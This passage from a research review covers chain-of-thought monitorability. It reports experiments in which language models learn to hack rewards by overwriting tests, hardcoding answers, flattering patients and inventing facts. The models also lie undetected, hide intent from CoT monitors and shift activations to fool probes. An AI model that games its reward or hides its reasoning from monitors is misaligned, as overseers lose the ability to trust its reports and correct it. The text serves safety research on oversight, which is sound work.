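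OpenAI notes in its safety overview that the findings that Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI has also seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

For a model like this, the framework could still predict whether a new reward will make the CoT less informative. But a developer who correctly classified a reward as orthogonal could no longer conclude that the monitor would work, because the CoT might have been uninformative before training began.

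### Writing from habit and writing from need

The framework mainly covers cases in which the model needs its CoT to do the task. The penalised agent may not have needed its CoT to delete a test's check. A model may write "I'll delete this check" only out of habit, which Korbak and colleagues call propensity. In that case, the penalty only has to break the habit, and the model can still carry out the hack as well as before.

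If the model can't carry out the hack without writing out its steps, removing the text also removes the ability. Suppose, in the invented example, that the hack needs forty written steps and the model passes only 30% of the time without writing them down. The concealed hack then earns 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, less than the 0.35 for honest work, so training favours honest work over hiding the hack from the monitor.

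A model might hide its intent by keeping the same reasoning steps and changing the words. Skaf and colleagues distinguish reasoning that moves inside the network, where the choice of words no longer matters, from reasoning that stays in the text in a form the monitor doesn't recognise. They found that small models penalised for using particular words in reasoning they needed for the task could learn to substitute other words.

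How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down depends partly on its architecture. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure a model's opaque serial depth, which is the longest sequence of dependent operations it can perform between one piece of readable text and the next. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to this depth. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes a depth of only 10, because the model can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

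For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculate that the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

where a token is a word or part of a word. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, so even a very long text adds only about 3%. This puts a ceiling on how long a chain of steps the model can work through before something has to appear in the CoT.

Other designs would remove this limit. Some experimental models feed their internal state straight back into the network as the next "thought", without turning it into words. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count, under which the depth of a standard Transformer is roughly

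layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the same model could take 1,000 wordless steps in a row, its depth would be about 5.2 million. No open model with an ordinary CoT exceeds 17,000 on this measure.

Penalising a CoT doesn't change this number, because Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure to ignore ordinary training, including training on the CoT. They still advise caution about training on the CoT because it can damage monitorability. Such penalties don't increase a model's capacity for silent reasoning. They can only change how the model uses that capacity and what it writes down.

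That room may already be considerable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time when it must answer immediately. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, compared with 3 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To compensate, the analysis includes ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks, each with an assumed score of zero for Astra. The main estimate would have been 2.5 hours without them. It falls to about a minute and a half, with the imaginary benchmarks still included, if Astra has to succeed 80% of the time.

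Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, but say the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Models can also benefit somewhat from text that means nothing to a reader. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that several frontier models solved more artificial problems when irrelevant filler text came before the answer, although it doesn't claim that this would help realistic misbehaviour escape a monitor's detection.

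### Necessary for what?

A hard task does not guarantee a revealing CoT, because a model may need to write to solve the task without needing to write about what the monitor is looking for. A coding agent could need thousands of words to understand a program but decide to delete a test without writing anything about it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, found consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks.

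In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, difficult medical cases to diagnose and removed one fact at a time to see how its answers changed. They counted the chain of thought (CoT) as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. Among correct answers that met this condition, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a note that the patient had a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never gave either fact as a reason.

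The model might have taken these facts into account in one quick step at the end, after using the CoT for everything else. To test this, the researchers took CoTs written without the fact and found the point where the model had settled on its answer. They then inserted the fact into the question without letting the model revise its reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore came through the CoT, even though a reader couldn't see it there.

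These omissions occurred on harmless tasks, in models of at most 31 billion parameters that nobody had trained to hide these facts. They still show that a model needing its CoT is not enough reason to trust a monitor. Bürger and colleagues suggest a stricter condition, that the misbehaviour itself must require many consecutive steps of reasoning devoted mainly to it. They expect a CoT to be monitorable when this condition holds, with several exceptions, including direct optimisation pressure on the CoT.

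## When does training against a monitor remove misbehaviour?

OpenAI's monitor could not see the agent's code, so the experiment did not show whether a monitor that could see it would have removed the hacking. In November 2026, Wong and colleagues trained a model against monitors that had access to everything it wrote, and most of their coding runs still ended in hacking. In other experiments from the same autumn, hacking almost disappeared. The outcome seems to depend on how well the monitor separates hacks from honest work, how the penalty reaches the model, and how much reward the model can get from honest work.

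### Monitors that can see the hack

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments with flawed rewards. The first is the coding environment in which the model can overwrite run_tests(). In the second, the model answers patients' medical questions, each with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis. Half of these suggestions are wrong. An answer earns 1.0 if it matches a physician's reference answer, but an incorrect answer still earns 0.5 if it agrees with the patient, so the model can hack the reward through sycophancy. In the third, the model writes short biographies of famous people and is scored on the number of facts, the share of them that are true and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, so the model can hack the reward by making facts up.

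The researchers switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning, so it wrote no CoT. Their study is therefore evidence about monitor pressure in general, but it can't show whether a model would remove a plan from its CoT.

They ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs learned to hack. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half its level before training.

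The team then tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. Its input was the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). The other was a judge, a much larger language model that read the problem and the response. Its instructions described reward hacking in general terms and didn't mention the loophole. If the monitor flagged a response, the response lost 3.0 in reward, the same amount it received for passing the tests.

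The model still hacked in most runs with either monitor. Training against the judge made it only slightly better at solving problems honestly, and left it far worse at this than the same training with the loophole closed. Training against the probe made it slightly worse than it was before training. The judge was shown the offending code, so giving a monitor the code is not enough to prevent hacking.

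Training against the judge favoured features of a response that made the judge more likely to miss a hack. In training against the probe, the model first settled on hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Once hacking had become common, the model's activations also shifted, so that the probe scored the same response lower in the trained model than in the original. Wong and colleagues found most of this shift in and near the layer that the probe was reading.

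### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

To test how much accuracy mattered, the team also built artificial monitors by reversing 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels at random. A model can't learn to exploit these errors because nothing about a response predicts them. The artificial monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which had scored 76% and 86% in tests before training.

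Wong and colleagues' estimate for the monitor with 90% accuracy, which favours honest work, follows from the environment's rewards. These also include 0.5 for code that runs. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking took off, so:

hacking: 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

trying to solve: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Because the penalty here is the same size as the reward for passing, the earlier condition for honest work to pay better reduces to:

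share of hacks flagged − share of honest attempts flagged > honest failure rate

Here the failure rate is 65%, so the monitor needs a difference of more than 65 percentage points. The real monitors' test results before training can go into the same formula:

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Artificial, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 40 |
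| Main judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67.3% | 3.5% | 63.8 |
| Another judge (GLM 5.1) | 67.0% | 4.2% | 62.8 |
| Probe trained on unrelated tasks | 51% | 9.6% | 41.4 |

Only the first monitor exceeds 65 points. On this estimate, the real monitors penalised hacking too little to make honest work worth more than hacking, even before the model had learned to evade them. Some of the hacking can therefore be explained without evasion.

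Evasion still matters. The two judges were almost equally accurate at the start, but GLM 5.1 lost less of its accuracy during training. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against the main judge. Letting the judges reason before giving a score helped the main judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

An earlier experiment gives a rough measure of how much exploitable errors cost. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models to answer questions about information they had been given, some of it embarrassing to the company they were working for. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that a detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. If the misses were random, a lie would earn on average

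2 − 3 × detection rate

and the truth would pay better as long as the detector caught more than a third of lies. In fact, with reinforcement learning, the model lied more than 85% of the time once the detector caught less than about 70 to 75%. It had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed, so the detection rate from before training no longer applied. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies.

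### How hard to press

A developer with a mediocre monitor might try a bigger penalty. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's sensitivity, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or rose with the monitor's score. To compare these settings, they measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking appeared.

Fewer runs hacked when the penalty made up more of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties didn't work, because the model learned the hack despite an occasional penalty and had no need to fool the monitor. But stronger pressure from a probe also correlated with larger shifts in the activations, though much more weakly (a magnitude of 0.24). With a double-weight penalty that rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into returning only wrong answers that the probe scored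 as innocent. These runs would count as successes if judged only on hacks and alarms, because they had neither.

A model's activations can shift during training without hiding any misbehaviour. In one run, a very sensitive probe at first flagged about 60% of attempts, although none was a hack. The activations shifted during training until these false alarms nearly stopped, and the model never started hacking.

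Another option is to drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. When a probe flagged the attempts, this kept the activations from shifting, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. Dropping attempts flagged by a judge didn't help. Even when the researchers used the true labels to drop every hack, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack left out failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, so these stayed in the training data and weren't penalised.

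Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, similarly found that removing hacks from training worked in only one of three runs. Penalties based on a probe's score worked much better. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic puzzles and a file containing the answer, and told it not to open the file. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted the probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. Subtracting a score based on a random direction in the activations had no effect, so the improvement came from the probe's information.

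Fel and colleagues also compared two ways to apply the penalty. One subtracts a score from the reward, which changes how often the model produces each kind of attempt. The other directly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the probe's score, so the model can lower the score of a given text by representing it differently. Both methods stopped the cheating. But direct adjustment cut the original probe's accuracy from 98% to 57%, little better than guessing, while the probe stayed at 87% to 90% with the other methods. A newly trained probe reached 97% or 98% in every case, so the information was still in the network.

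Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found the same contrast in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on coding problems with three known loopholes, using a monitor that they built beforehand and left unchanged. When the monitor's alarms reduced the reward, hacking stayed low in all three runs for 720 steps, twice the length of the original training, and the monitor still detected nearly all of a set of known hacks. When training instead adjusted the model directly to lower the monitor's score, those hacks no longer set off the alarm by the end. Unlike Wong and colleagues' model, this one wrote out its reasoning, and the monitor read activations from both the reasoning and the answer. The result is therefore closer to penalising a CoT, although the monitor never judged the text itself.

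If direct adjustment makes a fixed probe unreliable, a developer can keep retraining the probe. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tried both fixed and retrained probes on models that complied with harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the model soon learned to satisfy the probe while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmfulness fell substantially, and new probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as before training. In a separate honesty test, another model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

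The harmlessness result is less impressive given the quality of the answers. The models almost never refused outright. They often changed the subject to something harmless, and a large share of the responses were disrupted text. The training signal from the probe indicated what to avoid but not what a good answer would be. The honesty experiment did not have this problem, and its answers stayed coherent.

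### Knowing the hack and rewarding the alternative

The successful monitors had an advantage over Wong and colleagues' first probe because their designers knew what to look for. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had another language model write examples of the loopholes being exploited. They also included examples labelled as honest in which a model considers an exploit but rejects it, so the monitor learned not to penalise a model just for mentioning a hack. In a test on 553 responses from a model that had learned to hack, the monitor caught every hacked response and raised only 14 false alarms. Wong and colleagues also got much better results when they trained a probe on hacks from three of their earlier runs.

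A developer who can describe a loophole that precisely can often just close it, as OpenAI did twice during its own training run. A monitor is most useful against hacks that nobody has anticipated, but there is less evidence about those. Fel and colleagues did find some transfer when they gave their trained models chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that held the solution. The model that had learned to cheat on arithmetic opened the file 99% of the time, up from 30% before training. The penalised models opened it at most 0.4% of the time. However, this was the same hack in a new setting, and the training might work less well against an unfamiliar one.

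The arithmetic puzzles also had an unusually good honest strategy. Each puzzle gave a range containing the target number, which was always the lowest number in the range. A model that learned this could earn full reward without cheating, so the penalty hardly conflicted with the task reward. The conflict is much stronger when a model can't fix a bug but can earn the reward by deleting a test.

Wong and colleagues tested this by varying the difficulty of the coding problems. On their standard set, the model initially solved 20% of problems, and every unmonitored run hacked. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. To check whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking, they extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, but little changed. Hacking was also less common on easier problems when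 there was a monitor. This fits the condition above, since a model that succeeds more often at honest work needs less pressure from the monitor to prefer it.

The team then applied these lessons together in the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive, used a stronger judge and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. With probes, they discarded flagged attempts instead of penalising them, as they had before. In some cases, these changes reduced hacking to its level before training.

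In the medical environment, sycophantic hacking was 22.4 percentage points lower with the probe and 23.2 points lower with the judge than with no monitor. Both monitors reduced it to the level seen when the model was trained without the loophole. The probe was effective despite being quite a poor classifier. In an earlier test, it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of honest answers at its new setting. The researchers only dropped flagged answers, so false alarms removed some training data but did not punish the model for honest work. Performance fell by just 1.2 points.

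Removing misbehaviour was harder in the biography task. Training against the judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, almost eliminating it, but training against the probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Even with the judge, a model could make up many facts, because a biography counted as a hack only if it was very detailed and fewer than 20% of its facts were true. Correcting the reward worked better than training against a monitor in this case. The share of true facts was 11% without a monitor, 32% with the improved judge and 49% when the researchers removed the extra weight on detail.

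### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning usually includes a term that limits how far the model can drift from a reference version:

total reward = reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

This is called KL regularisation, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β penalises the model more for behaving differently from the reference.

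Cundy and Gleave found that this term could determine whether their model became honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies and β was below 0.05, about 90% of the trained model's answers were undetected lies. As they raised β, the deception rate fell towards zero. β mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. They also trained a model on a fixed set of paired answers instead of its own, which gave it little chance to discover how to evade the detector. That model lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

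Both methods limit the search for evasive behaviour, as one would expect if training can reinforce only what the model tries. But keeping a model close to a reference model preserves the reference's omissions as well as its honesty. Developers also want reasoning models to explore so that they find better solutions. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong regularisation is practical for the largest models, and note that training pipelines for reasoning models use increasingly low values of β. Their default was 0.1, while Wong and colleagues used 0.001. The two values are not directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards, but weak regularisation may have made evasion easier in Wong and colleagues' later study.

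Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, training models against deception probes while varying both β and the size of the penalty. According to Zhou and Tao, who adapted the paper's environment, honest models appeared when both were high enough, while hacking and evasion of the probe were common when β was low. This is probably because a large penalty discourages open hacking but also makes evasion more valuable, and strong regularisation then makes evasion harder to learn.

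The two groups that used Qwen and Llama models disagree about whether an ordinary reward penalty is enough to make a model's activations shift away from a probe. Wong and colleagues report that it was, contrary to Taufeeque and colleagues' findings. Training through the reward instead of adjusting the model directly therefore seems to lower the risk of this shift without removing it.

Most of this evidence concerns outputs and activations, but in *Reasoning under pressure*, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) studied how training incentives affect the monitorability of chains of thought. As Zhou and Tao summarise it, training that worked against the monitor made the chain of thought less monitorable even when the researchers controlled for accuracy on the task. This control makes the incentive itself a more likely cause, because a model's reasoning might also become less informative when the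 model gets better or worse at the task.

### When the alarms stop

Zhou and Tao's own experiment shows that a low monitor score can reveal little about the result of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write reasoning and then a short program. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the reward, and two hidden tests, which the researchers used to check the result. The main hack was to hardcode the answer to the visible test.

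Two of their monitors measured how early the model had settled on its answer. They cut the reasoning off partway, had the model answer immediately several times, and checked how often it gave the same program it later submitted. Settling early is suspicious because a hardcoded answer needs no working out. One monitor made five cuts, and the other made a single cut a quarter of the way through. Attempts in which the model settled earlier than the average for their group lost reward.

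The researchers trained three runs against each monitor. By the end, the median monitor score was exactly zero in all six, but the hidden tests gave very different results:

| Monitor and result | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts: hacks | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| Five cuts: honest solutions | 42.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| One cut: hacks | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| One cut: honest solutions | 0.8% | 30.5% | 34.4% |

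Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. In some, the model kept doing a fair amount of honest work. In others, it learned to commit later while submitting much the same hacks, and its hacking rate ended up close to the 98.4% of a run with no monitor. The average score was no more useful than the median. Among the runs with a single cut, the one that hacked 93% of the time had the lowest average.

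The scoring method partly explains the zeros. The penalty depended on how an attempt compared with the rest of its group, so the model was always under some pressure to commit later, however late it already did. A monitor with a fixed standard might be harder to satisfy. The better runs still hacked, and they might have worsened if training had continued past step 120, since one of the other runs switched to heavy hacking only at step 96. Three runs per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes happen, but too few to show how often.

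Zhou and Tao's third monitor was a probe. They had tested it in advance on activations from the end of the model's code, where it distinguished hacks from honest solutions reasonably well. During training, however, the software added a short exchange asking the model whether it had been truthful, then read the probe at a different position. The score there was about one in a billion from the first step, so the probe penalised practically nothing, and the model hacked at least 95% of the time in all three runs. This result shows that a broken monitor can produce the same reassuring score as a successful intervention, but it isn't evidence that models can evade probes.

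The hidden tests provided the separate check on behaviour that Zhou and Tao call for. A second monitor may not be separate enough. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade their main judge, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training dropped by 30% to 34% on the same responses. Hidden tests are also imperfect, since a program can hardcode enough answers to pass them. They are still harder to satisfy by accident, provided that the developer keeps them out of the reward and counts honest solutions as well as hacks. If the developer counted only hacks, a model that had stopped solving anything could be mistaken for one that had learned to solve problems honestly.

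## Can reasoning stop revealing misbehaviour when nobody grades it?

After its experiment, OpenAI advised against grading the CoT. That protects a monitor only if an ungraded CoT keeps revealing what the model does, which isn't guaranteed. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training shapes the CoT to help produce an output that earns reward. A monitor uses the CoT for a different purpose, to predict something about that output, such as whether it involves cheating. If the model can earn the reward without writing about the cheating, training gives it no incentive to write about it.

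### A reward that contradicts the prompt

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with three tasks. Each task had a true reward that matched the instructions in the prompt and a misspecified reward that didn't. Yan and Hewitt trained one copy of a model on each reward, using the same prompts for both. Neither reward depended on what the model wrote about the task in its chain of thought.

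| Task | The prompt asks for | The true reward favours | The misspecified reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Fair scores for two answers, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model | Equal scores, because human raters had liked the two answers equally | About 0.9 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude |
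| Coding | A program that passes every test | Passing all ten tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

Yan and Hewitt set each model's word limit so that about 90% of its answers before training would have met it, which gave limits from 909 to 1,472 words. They used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The monitor was a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. It was given the prompt and the CoT but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

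By the end of training, the models with misspecified rewards hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Yan and Hewitt calculated two versions of the monitorability score g-mean². The first measures how well the monitor identifies hacks that the misspecified reward caused, and averaged 0.13. The second measures how well it identifies which reward the model was trained on, and averaged 0.17. Both are below the 0.25 that a coin flip would score, because the monitor rarely flagged anything.

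In the length task, all three models learned to exceed the limit every time, sometimes writing three times the allowed number of words. Their CoTs mainly discussed how to stay within the limit, and the monitor treated this as evidence that they were following the instructions.

The monitor failed for other reasons in the other tasks. In the judging task, the models rarely wrote about which company's model had produced an answer, and no g-mean² score exceeded 0.04. In the coding task, some runs produced CoTs with a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for bugs, but in other runs of the same models the CoT shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The monitor did better than an older one, gpt-4.1-mini, on the length and coding tasks, but it caught no more hacks in the judging task, where the CoTs contained little for it to use.

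### Nobody rewarded hiding

Under the misspecified length reward, a model that openly planned to exceed the limit would have earned exactly as much as one that wrote about obeying it and then exceeded it, so the argument that explains OpenAI's penalised agent doesn't apply here. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that the models reasoned mainly about the prompt, while training changed their outputs.

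The monitorability scores were also low throughout training while hacking increased, so the CoTs didn't start out stating a plan to hack and later stop. Most of these results are better described as omission, although the CoTs in the length task would still have misled a reader.

In another test, Yan and Hewitt found that the CoTs in the length task were more informative than they looked. They had the original models, which had never learned to exceed the limit, write answers from these CoTs, and 85% to 93% of the answers were over the limit. The CoTs often outlined so many topics that covering them all would take too many words, but the monitor usually didn't recognise such outlines as a sign of hacking.

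Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt to check whether the problem came from the prompt contradicting the reward. Average monitorability stayed low, at 0.19 on the first version of g-mean² and 0.23 on the second, compared with 0.21 and 0.32 when the limit was stated. Monitorability rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose CoTs listed more topics, and fell for the other two models.

These hacks need little or no planning, so the result may not extend to hacks that need more. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, also chose hacks that need little or no planning and got a similar result with another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one environment, the reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusional idea, but only if summaries of past conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically. The model learned to treat these users differently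 from others, and its CoT rarely explained why.

For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll kept the model's parameters fixed and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's system prompt, its standing instructions, to earn more reward. The prompts that led to frequent hacking described the hack more consistently than the trained models' CoTs did. Deleting those descriptions reduced the hacking. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to have the same advantage with complex coding exploits, which CoT monitors can often detect already.

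### When training makes reasoning more informative

Even a correct reward does not guarantee informative reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answers. They measured how much the model's answer depended on its CoT by cutting the CoT short at different points. This dependence fell on 19 tasks. They also removed the answer from the CoT and checked whether another model gave the same answer from the CoT alone as from the CoT and the question together. Agreement fell on 17 tasks.

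On one matrix manipulation task, accuracy improved while the CoT shrank to a vague plan. The model probably didn't need the CoT for that task. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately improved about as much as one trained to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points.

Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and didn't materially decline afterwards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports a similar early rise in two small models, but the rise depended on the training data. When the models trained on mathematics problems, average g-mean² rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04 over the next 500. When they trained on a broad mixture of tasks, it rose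 by 0.15 and then by another 0.09 over the same periods. Training one of the models only on science made it significantly harder to monitor on coding questions.

Part of the disagreement with Yan and Hewitt probably comes from the tests. Most tests in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* rely on hints added to the prompt. Yan and Hewitt point out that a CoT often mentions such a hint just because it is in the prompt, which makes the monitor's job easier. If a model has learned a preference for Gemini from its reward, the prompt contains no such clue. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also attributes the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the reasoning. A better score on hint tests is therefore weak evidence that a CoT would reveal a hack learned from a flawed reward. This objection applies less to OpenAI's results,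 since its tests also include tasks in which models actually hack.

### Teaching the model to describe its reward

If models write mainly about what is in the prompt, adding a description of the reward to the prompt might make them write about the reward too. Yan and Hewitt's version of this method, which they call "reward description training", doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward.

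1. During an ordinary training run, the developer saves the model's outputs on 50 held-out prompts every ten steps, along with their rewards.
2. Another language model sees outputs from the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. The developer tries each description in the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward the most.
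4. Training starts again from the original model. Half of the attempts at each problem include the description in the prompt and half don't. The update treats all of them as if the description had been absent, so the model learns to bring up the reward without being told about it.

When all of the attempts got the description, nearly every CoT mentioned the reward, so training could not favour CoTs that mentioned it over CoTs that didn't. This is why only half of the attempts get the description.

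The descriptions were often accurate. For one model, the length reward's description was that high reward "is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit". After training with the descriptions, models wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution" in their CoTs. The monitor flagged 85% of cases on average, up from 18%. The averages below cover all three models, before and after the change in training:

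| Task | Hack rate | g-mean² for hacks caused by the reward | g-mean² for which reward was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 87% → 79% | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The overall gains are 24 and 42 percentage points. The two scores differ most in coding because a model trying to write a partly wrong program sometimes wrote one that failed every test. Yan and Hewitt did not count that as a hack, so the monitor's alarm counts as false in the first score, even though the CoT had stated the model's aim correctly.

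The method makes hacking easier to see but doesn't stop most of it. It also requires a second training run, and it didn't help in every case. When gpt-oss-120b trained with the description on the length task, its hack rate fell to 45%, but one monitorability score also fell, from 0.23 to 0.17, and the other stayed at 0.34.

It also caused false alarms on the control models, especially in the judging task. The description inferred for these models was that the reward favoured a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged CoTs that expressed this aim. But the description was accurate, because human raters had liked both answers equally in every pair and a model could earn full reward by always choosing a tie. The monitor may have detected a real flaw in the "true" reward.

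A developer who gets an accurate description may not need the second run. Reading that the reward favours Gemini whatever the quality of its answers should prompt them to fix the reward. The second run is more useful when the reward is hard to fix, for example because it comes from human ratings. The description will be harder to infer if a loophole affects only a few tasks. In these experiments, the same flaw applied to every problem, so any five prompts could reveal it.

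Anwar and colleagues took another approach, which doesn't involve guessing the reward. They reward a CoT for being informative about the output that follows it:

reward = [log P(output after its own CoT) − log average P(output after each CoT in the group)] / output length

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the output, and the group contains several CoTs written for the same prompt. A CoT such as "Output code" would fit almost any program equally well, so it would score close to zero. A CoT that described a particular method would make the matching program more probable and score higher. The method also penalises changes in how the model turns a given CoT into an output, to discourage the model from inventing a private code.

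Anwar and colleagues tried this method on a model that had learned to hack coding tests while evading a CoT monitor. Hacking fell from 86% to 27% of attempts, and the monitor's detection rate for the remaining hacks rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model just for writing CoTs of about the same length raised detection to only 3.9%. The method is a form of CoT pressure, but the reward doesn't depend on any monitor's verdict, so the model isn't learning what a particular monitor misses. They have not yet established whether the gains would persist after further training.

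### Spillover from graded outputs

Yan and Hewitt's rewards never penalised a model for mentioning anything. Developers often penalise what a model writes in its final answers, such as insults or dangerous advice, and this can also change the CoT. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this feedback spillover, a term from Marks and colleagues, and describes two forms of it.

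Conditional spillover happens because the answer tends to resemble the reasoning that led to it. Suppose a developer takes away 1 point whenever an answer mentions cheating. In an invented example, this happens in 60% of attempts whose CoT discusses cheating and 10% of attempts whose CoT doesn't. The first group loses 0.6 points on average and the second loses 0.1. Training updates the whole attempt, so it favours a silent CoT as if the developer had penalised the CoT itself:

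effective CoT penalty = 1 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5

Parametric spillover happens because the same parameters produce the CoT and the answer. Training a model to write less about cheating in its answers may make it less likely to write about cheating anywhere, including in its CoT. A developer could reduce conditional spillover by updating the model only on the words of the answer, but the change could still affect the CoT through the shared parameters.

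The *Roadmap* cites a case in which penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output also suppressed mentions of cheating in its CoT, but the model kept cheating. OpenAI got the same result by penalising the CoT directly. The *Roadmap* says it is unclear whether such indirect pressure could also lead a model to encode its reasoning in a form that people can't read.

Anwar and colleagues cite Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) for the finding that output supervision can produce obfuscation that generalises to unseen tasks. If so, a developer who checked the CoT only on the training tasks could miss some of the obfuscation.

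A model's ordinary training also provides a little evidence. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot tested four published stages of OLMo-3, an open model, by planting a wrong answer as a hint in the text around each question. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, the CoT concealed the hint's influence in 43% of the cases where the model followed it. The rate rose above 50% after the next stage, which trained the model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, and stayed above 50% after reinforcement learning. The model sometimes changed a constant or dropped a minus sign until its working led to the planted answer. The rise in concealment could be spillover, but the training examples also changed between stages, and Dhoot studied only one family of models.

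### Learning from an earlier model's reasoning

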